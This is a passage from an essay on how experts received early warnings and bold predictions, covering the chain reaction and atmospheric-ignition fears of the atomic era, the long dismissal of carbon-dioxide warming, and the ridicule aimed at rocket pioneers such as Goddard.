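The physicists also tried to warn the US government. Soon after the March experiment, Fermi explained the possibilities to a Navy committee in what Szilard called "his cautious way", and nothing came of it. In July Szilard calculated that uranium and graphite together might sustain a chain reaction. He and Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, so they drove to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein to warn the Belgians. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he quickly saw what it meant. Alexander Sachs, an economic adviser who had worked for the New Deal, told Szilard that a letter from Einstein should go to President Roosevelt and offered to deliver it.

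Szilard drafted Einstein's letter, which is dated August 2, 1939. Engadget's *Nuclear warfare and the technology of peace* (2017) quotes the letter's description of powerful bombs as "conceivable — though much less certain". Nordmann complained about writers who start with a possibility and end by treating it as a fact. In the letter, Einstein asked for attention while still describing the bombs as uncertain.

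Sachs did not see the president until October. Roosevelt then appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard told the committee he needed about $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, answered that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars. Wigner said this was very interesting, and that if weapons mattered so little, perhaps the Army's budget could be smaller, and Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

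A few days earlier, Szilard had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him the graphite. Its director of research said he was a gambling man but wasn't sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money.

The government's money did not arrive until the spring of 1940. Szilard said that from the end of June 1939 until then, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium. Fermi became interested in cosmic rays while he waited. In February 1940 Szilard, who had fought for secrecy, submitted a paper on the uranium–graphite system. He told the government, through Einstein, that he would publish it unless officials acted, which led to another meeting.

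In June 1940 Briggs told a new group of scientific advisers that he would dissolve it at the end of its first meeting. They were discussing spending about half a million dollars. Briggs was concerned that if the chain reaction then proved impossible, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward that some of the advisers were foreigners or recent citizens. Szilard said dissolving the group stopped the work for another six months.

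The officials had better reasons to hesitate than Szilard's account suggests. In the spring of 1939, he and Fermi tested uranium in water and believed they had shown that it would sustain a chain reaction. But George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would capture more of them without splitting. Few other physicists were urging the government on. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought that any application was too distant to examine carefully, and that the next generation would build the weapon if anyone did.

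These are good reasons for a low estimate, but a low estimate was enough to justify spending $6,000. If the graphite experiment had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a wartime loss, it was worth doing if that loss would exceed $6 million. Spending half a million dollars required better evidence. Briggs's worry about Congress, however, was that a failure would hurt the people who had approved the spending. Alexander's volcanologists had the same incentive in reverse, since they kept their reputations by never raising an alarm.

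The same experiment could reassure one reader and alarm another. Joliot's group had tested a large mass of uranium in water and found that the reaction died out. "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", an article by J. Harrington in the May 1940 Scientific American, described what appears to be this work. The French physicists had warned that their result might apply only to their own arrangement, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. Szilard had read Joliot's paper that winter. Fermi told him he thought "not much" of it, but Szilard had noticed how close the reaction came to sustaining itself and thought that replacing the water with graphite would be enough to make it do so.

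In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg discusses Harrington's article and points out that such evidence does not cover conditions that people can deliberately change. Rutherford's 1933 calculation had the same limit.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists joked about destroying the planet long before they had any way to do it. Badash and colleagues trace the idea to 1903, when Frederick Soddy called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. That same year, Rutherford playfully suggested that a wave of atomic disintegration might turn the globe into helium or similar gases. He later told a friend not to be alarmed, because if this were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet."

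In 1922 Francis Aston, whose measurements showed that four hydrogen atoms weigh more than one helium atom, imagined an experiment that got out of control and turned the Earth into a new star. He told the British Association that the chance was too remote to consider seriously, though he wrote elsewhere that people must always consider it. He and Rutherford knew that the energy existed, but they couldn't calculate the risk because nobody had proposed a way for the reaction to spread. Rutherford's argument was sensible, but it covered only conditions that had already occurred on Earth.

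At a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would make more of them fuse. Hans Bethe, who was there, described the meeting in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this a terrible possibility and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", and he recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced.

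Emil Konopinski later made a fuller calculation at Los Alamos, and in 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works:

1. Nitrogen nuclei have positive charges and repel one another, so they rarely fuse unless they are extremely hot.
2. When two nuclei do fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electron volts, and the fragments share this energy with nearby nuclei, which heats them.
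3. The nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays.
4. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen.

The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain. In their most pessimistic calculation, nuclei fused whenever they touched, at any energy, and every fusion released the full 17.7 million electron volts. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is far wider.

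The report's summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, says that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started" at any temperature. This dismissal is much stronger than Harrington's, because rearranging the uranium could overcome his objection, while making the air hotter would not make Teller's idea work. The physicists also followed Szilard's version of caution by assuming the worst at each uncertain step of the calculation and then checking whether the danger remained.

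In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the missing measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Nobody told them directly why the government wanted it measured. They found that the nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, which widened the margin of safety further.

### The odds attributed to Compton

In a popular version of this story, the physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945 knowing it had a small chance of ending the world. The usual source for the odds is a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton approved the test after calculating a chance of slightly less than one in three million. Other retellings give three in a million, which is nine times as high.

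In a world of about 2.3 billion people, a one-in-three-million chance of killing everyone equals about 770 expected deaths, and a three-in-a-million chance equals 6,900. Either figure could be weighed against the benefits of a test, but there is little reason to believe anyone calculated the odds. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. The known calculation compares the rates at which air gains and loses energy, and does not produce such odds.

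Other parts of the popular version are also wrong. The 2023 film *Oppenheimer* shows Oppenheimer discussing the danger with Einstein, but Wiescher and Langanke consider such a meeting unlikely. Oppenheimer took a train to see Compton, and they talked at Compton's vacation home in Michigan. Fermi did offer bets before the test on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but Bethe said Fermi was joking to relieve the tension. Bethe himself feared that the bomb would fizzle. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said of the ignition theory in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus.

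Bethe may have made the question sound more settled than it was in 1945. Wiescher and Langanke point out that without measurements of nitrogen fusion, physicists could not call ignition impossible. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it seem safe by comparison. But the 1946 report also recommended further work, because its argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

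A calculation can also be wrong, and when the calculated chance is tiny, the possibility of a mistake may matter more than the result. Suppose physicists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error. Suppose also that when there is an error, the true chance is one in ten thousand. The overall chance is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good record of how often such calculations fail.

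Looking for the error is more useful, as the physicists did when Konopinski reworked the problem and researchers at Oak Ridge measured what he had had to assume. This is harder for people who weren't involved in the calculation. Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted knowing little nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Compton was in a similar position, despite his rank. Bethe said that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's better one, and that the idea still haunted Compton when he gave his interview.

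## The greenhouse effect and the long rejection of human-caused warming

Global warming from carbon dioxide is a different kind of case from atomic energy. The idea came from physics, not fiction, and the warming required no new invention because it is a side effect of burning coal and oil. People were already burning coal on a large scale when a scientist first calculated the effect. Partly for this reason, Nordmann exempted warnings about warming from his complaint about speculation. Yet for about half a century after 1900, most of the experts who mentioned the idea rejected it. A claim can therefore seem too strange to take seriously even when it did not come from fiction.

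### An answer to the ice ages

In the 1820s the French physicist Joseph Fourier realized that air lets sunlight in more easily than it lets out the ground's heat, which leaves as invisible infrared radiation. According to Spencer Weart's history *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (American Institute of Physics, 2026), the American painter and amateur scientist Eunice Foote put carbon dioxide in a glass tube in 1856, set it in the sun and measured how much it heated up. She suggested that the Earth would have been warmer if its air had once held more of the gas, but scientists ignored her. Three years later the physicist John Tyndall, working in London, showed that water vapor and carbon dioxide absorb infrared radiation, although they make up only a small part of the air.

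The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the size of the effect in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896) to find out whether a fall in carbon dioxide could have caused the ice ages. To estimate how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapor absorb infrared radiation, he used measurements of the moon's radiation at different heights above the horizon, since radiation from a low moon passes through more air. He then balanced the heat arriving and leaving for each ten-degree band of latitude in each season. He also included the extra warming that occurs because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat.

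Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 °C near the equator and 6 °C farther north. An ice age would require carbon dioxide to fall to between 55% and 62% of its level at the time. He also noticed that each time the amount of gas is multiplied by the same number, the temperature rises by about the same number of degrees, a rule that still holds approximately. Multiplying the gas by 1.5 would add about 3.4 °C, and doing so again would add about 3.4 °C more.

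Arrhenius's numbers were poor, mainly because of the data he had. *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming* (Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, 2016) explains that the instrument used for the moon measurements was accurate only at wavelengths below 3 micrometers, while one of carbon dioxide's main absorption bands is at 15 micrometers. He also assumed that clouds, winds and ocean currents would stay the same as the Earth warmed. *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (Weart, 1997) calls the calculations "almost worthless", except as a sign that the effect might be large. That is a little harsh, since Arrhenius got the direction of the change and the multiplication rule right.

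Arrhenius's colleague Arvid Högbom calculated that burning the world's coal, about 500 million tons a year, added roughly a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air each year. At that rate, the amount would double in a thousand years if all of it stayed there. Arrhenius expected the oceans to absorb most of it and estimated that doubling would take about 3,000 years, though by 1908 he thought that warming might appear within a few centuries. He looked forward to the warming, and in 1896 he told an audience that their descendants would live "under a warmer sky". The chemist Walther Nernst imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate.

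Arrhenius thus claimed that people could warm the planet, slowly and to their benefit. This was a side issue in a paper about ice ages.

### Ångström's tube

The first serious objection came in 1900 from another Swede, the physicist Knut Ångström. His assistant, a Herr Koch, shone infrared radiation through a 30-centimeter tube of carbon dioxide. The tube held somewhat less of the gas than a column of air reaching to the top of the atmosphere. When Koch removed a third of the gas, the share of radiation it absorbed fell only from about 10% to 9.6%. Ångström concluded that the gas was already absorbing nearly all the radiation it could, which physicists call saturation, so adding more would make almost no difference.

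Koch's measurement was slightly wrong, since the share should have fallen to about 9%. But a perfect measurement would not have saved the argument, because Ångström was treating the whole atmosphere as a single sheet of glass. Weart and Pierrehumbert (2007), in *A Saturated Gassy Argument*, explain what happens when the air is treated as a stack of layers:

1. Each layer absorbs some of the infrared radiation from below, then radiates energy both up and down.
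2. Radiation escapes into space only from a height where the air above is too thin to stop it.
3. Extra carbon dioxide makes that thin air absorb more, so the radiation has to escape from higher up.
4. The higher air is colder and radiates less, so the Earth now loses less heat than it receives from the sun.
5. The air and ground below warm up until the loss matches the gain again.

Air in the lower atmosphere cools by roughly 6.5 °C for each kilometer of height. If the average height from which radiation escapes to space rises by 150 meters, the radiation leaves from air that is about 1 °C colder. That air has to warm by about 1 °C to restore the balance, and the ground warms with it. This happens whether or not absorption near the ground is saturated.

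Climate scientists measure the initial imbalance in watts per square meter of the Earth's surface and call it the forcing. A standard approximation for carbon dioxide is:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, ln 2 is about 0.693, so the forcing is about 3.7 watts per square meter. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square meter of sunlight, so the imbalance is about 1.5%. The radiation an object gives off increases with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the temperature has to rise by only about a quarter of 1.5%. The Earth radiates to space at an average of about 255 degrees above absolute zero, which makes the warming about 1 °C. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapor that Arrhenius included, add further warming.

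The saturation argument was partly right, because each additional ton of gas adds less warming than the one before, but it still adds some. By the formula, raising the concentration from 280 to 380 parts per million adds about 1.6 watts per square meter, while raising it from 560 to 660 adds only about 0.9.

Arrhenius did not have this formula in 1901, but he replied to Ångström that year with a long paper attacking Koch's measurement and arguing that absorption in the upper layers of the atmosphere was important. Other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. The American physicist W. J. Humphreys came close to the same point in 1920, writing that doubling carbon dioxide would hardly change the total radiation absorbed but would affect the "vertical distribution or location of the absorption". That change in location is what warms the planet, but Humphreys treated it as a detail.

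### Callendar's evidence

The idea had almost no active supporters left when Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, presented a paper to the Royal Meteorological Society in February 1938. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, he estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that three quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this should warm the world by 0.003 °C a year.

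Arrhenius had offered only a calculation, but Callendar also had observations. He averaged the records of 147 weather stations by hand and found that the land had warmed by about 0.3 °C since 1880, or about 0.06 °C a decade. By his calculation, carbon dioxide explained roughly half of this warming. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) compared his temperature figures with a modern reconstruction that used far more stations, and found that the two agree remarkably well.

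Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence". According to *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate* (Perkowitz, 2021), he also suggested that only an expert could understand how movements of the air change the way it absorbs radiation. The remark was condescending, but the objection was real, because Callendar had calculated only how heat moves as radiation and had left out convection, the rising of warm air. Callendar also admitted that nobody could calculate how clouds would respond.

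Other critics doubted that carbon dioxide had increased at all. Old measurements varied with the wind, rose near a flock of sheep, and fell in London on a bank holiday. Callendar used only the measurements he thought represented clean air. Air trapped in polar ice later showed that he had chosen well, but in 1938 a skeptic could reasonably have suspected him of picking the numbers that suited his theory.

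His critics were also right about the warming itself. Climate scientists now attribute most of the rise before 1940 to natural causes. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) write in *The Sky is Rising!* that the human influence probably did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s. Callendar was right that carbon dioxide was increasing and that it warms the Earth, but wrong to think he could already see its effect. Simpson's "coincidence" fairly described much of the evidence he had, but it was not a good reason to reject the mechanism, which would have been just as sound if thermometers had shown no warming.

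### Water vapor and Plass's calculations

Most meteorologists thought water vapor already absorbed the radiation that carbon dioxide would absorb, and they considered this objection decisive. Water vapor is far more plentiful, and measurements at the time seemed to show that the two gases absorbed the same wavelengths. Fleming's *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change* quotes Simpson's 1929 statement of the accepted view, which gave three reasons why carbon dioxide could not matter: its absorption band was too narrow, the existing gas already had its full effect, and water vapor dominated the same band. A US Weather Bureau publication of 1941 called the overlap a "fatal blow". The American Meteorological Society's *Compendium of Meteorology* (1951) reported that the carbon dioxide theory "was never widely accepted" and that scientists had abandoned it because of the overlap. It described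 the recent warming as a normal fluctuation.

The wavelengths absorbed by carbon dioxide and water vapor overlap less than early measurements suggested. Each gas absorbs at many separate, narrow wavelengths, called lines. At sea level, collisions between molecules broaden these lines, and early instruments blurred them further into solid bands. In the thin, cold air higher up, the lines are narrow, with gaps between them, and the strongest carbon dioxide lines do not exactly match the water lines. The upper air is also very dry, because water vapor condenses as it rises and cools, while carbon dioxide stays well mixed. So at the heights where radiation escapes to space, carbon dioxide absorbs wavelengths that water vapor lets through.

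In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 4 °C. He published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read, and hardly anyone noticed. Opinion changed because the US armed forces paid for detailed studies during the 1940s of infrared radiation in the upper air, where their bombers flew. In 1952 Lewis Kaplan used the new data and a computer to show that more carbon dioxide must change the balance of radiation there.

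Gilbert Plass, a physicist who normally worked on weapons, then did the full calculation, wavelength by wavelength and layer by layer. In 1956 he reported that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 3 to 4 °C and that emissions at the 1956 rate would raise the temperature by 1.1 °C a century. Like Callendar, he left out changes in clouds, and one authority warned that his figures would need "many strong revisions". But he had shown that the arguments from saturation and overlap were wrong.

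Plass was less successful as a forecaster. In a 1959 article in *Scientific American*, he predicted that the world would warm by more than 3 °F, or about 1.7 °C, by the end of the century. Anderson and colleagues put the actual warming over the whole twentieth century at about 0.6 °C. Callendar's earlier forecast of 0.16 °C was too low, mainly because he assumed that emissions would not grow.

### Why the oceans did not absorb it all

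Even if carbon dioxide could warm the Earth, it might not stay in the air long enough to do so. The oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the atmosphere, and in 1924 the scientist Alfred Lotka wrote that they would take up 95% of any carbon dioxide added to the air. Callendar replied that only the surface water touches the air and that the rest would take thousands of years to circulate. Nobody knew who was right, and as late as 1957 one review found that estimates of how long a carbon dioxide molecule stays in the air before entering the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years.

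Radioactive carbon provided a way to find out. Living things contain a little carbon-14, but coal and oil are so old that theirs has decayed. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess found that recent wood contained a smaller share of carbon-14 than older wood, which meant that carbon from fossil fuels was building up in the air. His first data showed so little of this carbon that the oceans seemed to be absorbing nearly all the rest. Suess and Roger Revelle, who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, then estimated that a typical molecule of carbon dioxide in the air enters the sea within about ten years, which seemed to support Lotka.

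Revelle realized that much of the carbon dioxide seawater absorbs returns to the air. The gas makes the water more acidic, and the resulting chemical changes push some of it back out. He calculated that when carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10%, the total carbon dissolved in the surface water has to rise by only about 1% to balance it, a tenth of what a simple proportional calculation would suggest. If the surface water and the air started with equal amounts of carbon, about 10 of every 11 tons added would stay in the air until deeper water reached the surface.

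Revelle hardly seems to have noticed what he had found. Weart discovered that Revelle had taped the famous paragraph onto his draft as an afterthought, though it nearly contradicted the main argument. The rest of the 1957 paper still said that the oceans must have absorbed most of the carbon dioxide from fuel. Two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained the chemistry clearly in 1959, and other scientists then began to understand it.

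Scientists still did not know whether carbon dioxide was increasing. A Scandinavian network of 15 stations had recorded levels that differed by up to a factor of two between sites, and many scientists thought that detecting a trend would take decades. Charles David Keeling, a young geochemist whom Revelle hired, suspected that better instruments and cleaner air would remove most of the noise. He measured the gas in Antarctica and on the Mauna Loa volcano in Hawaii, and in 1960, with only two full years of Antarctic data, he reported that it was rising. An unusual natural release of the gas had exaggerated that first increase, but the measurements at Mauna Loa rose year after year.

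Keeling's early readings were about 315 parts per million. The Met Office's *Rising greenhouse gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils* gives a global average of 425.6 for 2025, 53% above the preindustrial level of about 278. By the formula above, that increase amounts to a forcing of about 2.3 watts per square meter. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 temperature at 1.43 ± 0.13 °C above the 1850–1900 average. Other gases contributed to the warming, and smoke and other particles offset some of it.

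The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably cause 2.5 to 4 °C of warming, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

| Scientist | Warming from a doubling | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5–6 °C | Doubling in about 3,000 years | A 53% rise above the preindustrial level by 2025 |
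| Callendar, 1938 | 2 °C | 0.16 °C of warming by 2000 | About 0.6 °C |
| Plass, 1956 and 1959 | 3–4 °C | More than 1.7 °C by 2000 | About 0.6 °C |

These scientists were much more accurate about whether carbon dioxide could warm the Earth than about how soon it would. Arrhenius and Callendar were also wrong about whether the warming would do harm. Callendar expected better harvests in the north and thought that "the return of the deadly glaciers should be delayed indefinitely," so even a reader who fully accepted his paper would have had no reason to burn less coal.

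### Was it the physics or the balance of nature?

Callendar began his paper by predicting that few people familiar with the atmosphere would admit that human activities could have "any influence upon phenomena of so vast a scale". If he was right, the technical objections may have mattered less than a belief that people could not affect anything so large.

That belief was common. Many scientists assumed that nature corrects its own disturbances: the oceans would absorb extra carbon dioxide, plants would grow faster, and any warming would produce clouds that reflected sunlight. One respected expert wrote in 1948 that the carbon cycle's "self-regulating mechanisms" could cope with the carbon from fossil fuels. A 1942 textbook stated "with confidence" that people do not influence climate "except locally and transiently". These statements are better evidence of the belief than Callendar's opening,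 because they come from people who held it rather than from someone complaining about it.

The belief in a balance had some support, since life could not have survived for hundreds of millions of years in a wildly unstable climate. But these scientists also knew that ice had once covered northern Europe, so any balance allowed very large changes. The geological record, like Rutherford's calculation about protons, also covered only conditions that had already occurred, and nobody had ever burned a large share of the world's coal within a few centuries.

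The argument that the atmosphere was too vast for people to change was weaker still, because Högbom had answered it in the 1890s. He found that burning coal released about as much carbon as natural processes added to or removed from the air. A year's smoke is tiny compared with the atmosphere, but simple arithmetic shows that adding a thousandth to the air's carbon dioxide every year would increase it by a tenth in a century if the gas stayed there. Whether it would stay was a real question, but the answer depended on the oceans, not on the size of the atmosphere.

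The technical arguments clearly persuaded some people. The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin had explained the ice ages by large changes in the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which gave him a strong motive to keep Arrhenius's hypothesis. He gave it up after Ångström published, so the tube experiment must have strongly influenced him. Opinion also began to shift in the 1950s, soon after Plass and Revelle answered the main objections, as one would expect if those objections had mattered.

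But the technical arguments can't explain why the replies had so little effect. Arrhenius answered Ångström within about a year, Hulburt published a better calculation in 1931, and Callendar argued in 1941 that the two gases' bands did not fully overlap. If meteorologists had rejected the theory only because of saturation and overlap, these papers should have reopened the question. Callendar's argument convinced some scientists and others kept an open mind, but the *Compendium* repeated the old objection ten years later. The belief in a natural balance probably hurt the theory mainly by making people think the replies were not worth checking.

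Even the theory's supporters expected the warming to be slow and pleasant, so wrongly dismissing the theory seemed harmless. Callendar also suspected that pride kept critics from accepting it. Nautilus reports that in 1960 he listed reasons for the theory's unpopularity and ended with "They did not think of it themselves!" But he was not a neutral judge, and a meteorologist could have objected to his treatment of convection on scientific grounds.

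The belief in a balance weakened for reasons that had little to do with carbon dioxide. By the late 1950s, people were worried about radioactive fallout that spread around the world and about pesticides such as DDT. Weart suggests that these worries made it easier to imagine people changing the climate, and may have helped win support for expensive measurements. If so, public attitudes affected how plausible human-caused warming sounded, both when scientists rejected it and when they began to accept it.

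Doubt continued after Keeling. Temperatures over land fell slightly from the 1940s until about 1975, and in 1969 the climate historian Hubert Lamb called the effects of carbon dioxide "doubtful". A year later the climatologist Helmut Landsberg estimated that the rise in carbon dioxide might bring 2 °C of warming over 400 years, which he thought could "hardly be called cataclysmic". These doubts were more reasonable than those of the 1940s because they were about the size and timing of the warming, rather than whether it could happen.

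### A consensus that few people had studied

An outsider in 1951 would have found nearly all the experts against the theory. Chivers's layperson, faced with Soddy and Rutherford, at least knew that the specialists disagreed. A reader of the *Compendium* would have learned only that experts had rejected the theory, and would have had to be unusually stubborn to keep believing it.

The weight of that agreement depends on how many of the experts had investigated the question themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the outsider starts by giving the theory a 20% chance, and that each independent rejection by an expert halves the odds that it is true. If ten experts reject it after separate investigations, the chance falls to about 0.02%. If all ten are repeating the result of one experiment, their rejections count only once, and the chance falls to about 11%. The meteorologists were much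 closer to the second case, because few of them had worked on the problem and many relied on the same early measurements of absorption.

According to Weart, the consensus had little research behind it. Most writers on the causes of climate change offered only a few sentences of argument, and climatologists and physicists could each assume that someone else had settled the matter. Climatology was then a minor branch of meteorology that mainly compiled statistics for farmers and engineers, and an ambitious scientist had little reason to spend years on a question that colleagues considered closed. Physicists did study how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, but they were testing quantum theory, so they measured the positions of the absorption lines and rarely their strength.

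Neglect by experts is still not a reason to believe an idea, since most neglected ideas are probably wrong and experts often ignore them because they can quickly see why. Given the data of 1938, a meteorologist could reasonably have said that Callendar's theory was unproven and his calculation too simple. The textbook's mistake was the phrase "with confidence", because the physics of the time was too poor to show either that carbon dioxide mattered or that it didn't.

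An outsider would have needed to learn a good deal of physics to find the flaw in Ångström's reasoning, but could have asked what measurements the experts were relying on and how old they were. When Callendar needed figures for infrared absorption in 1938, he had to cite papers from 1905 and 1911.

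## Spaceflight, asteroid impacts and molecular machines

Most of the experts who rejected Callendar's theory gave it only a few sentences, but three other claims met open mockery. Rockets have since carried people to the Moon, and governments have accepted that an asteroid could wreck civilization, but nobody has built the molecular assemblers that Eric Drexler described in 1986. These three cases offer a small test of whether ridicule is evidence that a claim is false.

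### Rockets in a vacuum

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, Robert Goddard, an American physicist, and Hermann Oberth, a student from Transylvania, each worked out how a rocket could leave the Earth. All three had read Jules Verne, and Goddard also admired H.G. Wells. Astronomy's *Jan. 13, 1920* (2026) reports that Goddard spent his youth reading science fiction about space travel. Verne's travelers leave in a shell fired from a 900-foot cannon, which the three men replaced with a rocket. To reach escape speed in that distance, the shell would have to accelerate at more than 20,000 times the acceleration due to gravity, which would crush everyone inside.

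A rocket moves by throwing gas backward. If a 100-kilogram rocket expels one kilogram of gas at 2,400 meters a second, the rest of the rocket gains about 24 meters a second in the other direction. As the rocket burns fuel it gets lighter, so each further kilogram of gas adds more speed. Adding up all these small gains gives the rocket equation, which Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

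Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometers a second. If all the energy in Bickerton's nitroglycerin went into the exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometers a second, and the rocket would have to weigh about 24 times as much at the start as at the end. That is a severe requirement, but if the rocket drops its empty casing halfway, each of the two stages needs a ratio of only about 5. The rocket equation has no term for air to push against, because a rocket doesn't need any. It also ignores gravity and air resistance, which raise the requirement further.

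The Smithsonian Institution published Goddard's treatise on high-altitude rockets around the start of 1920. According to StarDate, he suggested proving that a rocket had left the Earth by crashing a small amount of explosive into the new Moon and watching for the flash through telescopes. Most newspapers responded with intense curiosity and some with amused cartoons, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*. People now remember the harshest response, a New York Times editorial of January 13, 1920, titled "A Severe Strain on Credulity".

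Its writer accepted the rocket as a way to reach the upper atmosphere, and the text reproduced in *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* begins by calling it "a practicable, and therefore promising device" for that purpose. But he doubted that it could reach the Moon. He thought that once the rocket left the air, its explosions could neither speed it up nor keep it going, because it would need "something better than a vacuum against which to react". In the passage printed by the Mid-Hudson Astronomical Association, he adds that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

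High-school physics supported Goddard. By Newton's third law, the rocket pushes on the gas and the gas pushes back on the rocket, whatever surrounds them. Air only hinders the rocket. Goddard had also tested this by firing charges in a tank from which he had pumped most of the air, and he reported the results in the same treatise that the writer was mocking.

He also compared Goddard with the novelist Verne, who had saved his travelers from circling the Moon forever by having them fire rockets. The editorial, quoted in *Something Better than a Vacuum Against Which to React*, treats this as a scientific mistake, "pardonable enough in him as a romancer" but harder to explain in a scientist. But Verne was right that rockets work in a vacuum.

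The writer had better grounds for his last remark, that the flash on the Moon "will be believed when it is done" (text reproduced by the blog We Love Garrett Reisman, 2008). Goddard had shown that the trip was physically possible, but he was far from having the technology to make it. His first liquid-fueled rocket, in 1926, rose 41 feet.

On July 17, 1969, the day after Apollo 11 set off for the Moon, the Times printed a correction saying that "a rocket can function in a vacuum as well as in an atmosphere" and that it regretted the error. The question was already settled by then, since satellites had been in orbit for twelve years. But the mockery may have done lasting harm. StarDate attributes part of Goddard's later secrecy to the editorial, and because he published so little, other engineers could not build on much of his work.

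### What Woolley meant by "utter bilge"

The astronomer Richard Woolley made the other famous dismissal of spaceflight in January 1956, when reporters asked him about interplanetary travel as he landed in London to become Astronomer Royal. Time's *Utter Bilge?* quoted his answer that month: "It's utter bilge. I don't think anybody will ever put up enough money". He went on to ask what good it would do. Watson's *Reaching for the Stars* gives a longer version, in which Woolley says astronomers would learn much more about the universe by spending the same money on first-class equipment.

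People often quote the first sentence alone, as if Woolley had denied that rockets could reach space. A 2004 letter in Times Higher Education defends him. According to the letter, Woolley was answering questions about flying saucers and trips to the Moon, and his insult was aimed at the writing about space travel. He said that a trip to the Moon would cost as much as a major war, and he already knew about the plans to launch small satellites. The letter appeared 48 years after Time's version and words his remarks differently, but in both his main objection is the cost.

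Woolley's estimate of the cost was quite good. The Apollo program cost about $25 billion, and the United States had spent roughly $30 billion on the Korean War. He was wrong to think that nobody would pay. That was a political forecast, and as an astronomer he had no special knowledge of how far two rival governments would go to beat each other. After Sputnik a reporter asked whether he stood by his remark. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Reasons for optimism*, he replied that it depended on what one meant by utter bilge, which was a weak defense, though one with some merit.

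A Spectator columnist writing as Pharos (1956) thought Woolley deserved a medal and went further than he had, complaining of "grown men" who "indulge their fantasies in solemn books and speeches" and suggesting they take up model yachting. Supporters of spaceflight could be just as scornful. In The Spectator's *Going Up* (1957), published a few months before Sputnik, a member of the British Interplanetary Society placed the Astronomer Royal in a "crackpot fringe" that denied the possibility of space travel, though Woolley had not told Time that it was impossible.

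### The giggle factor

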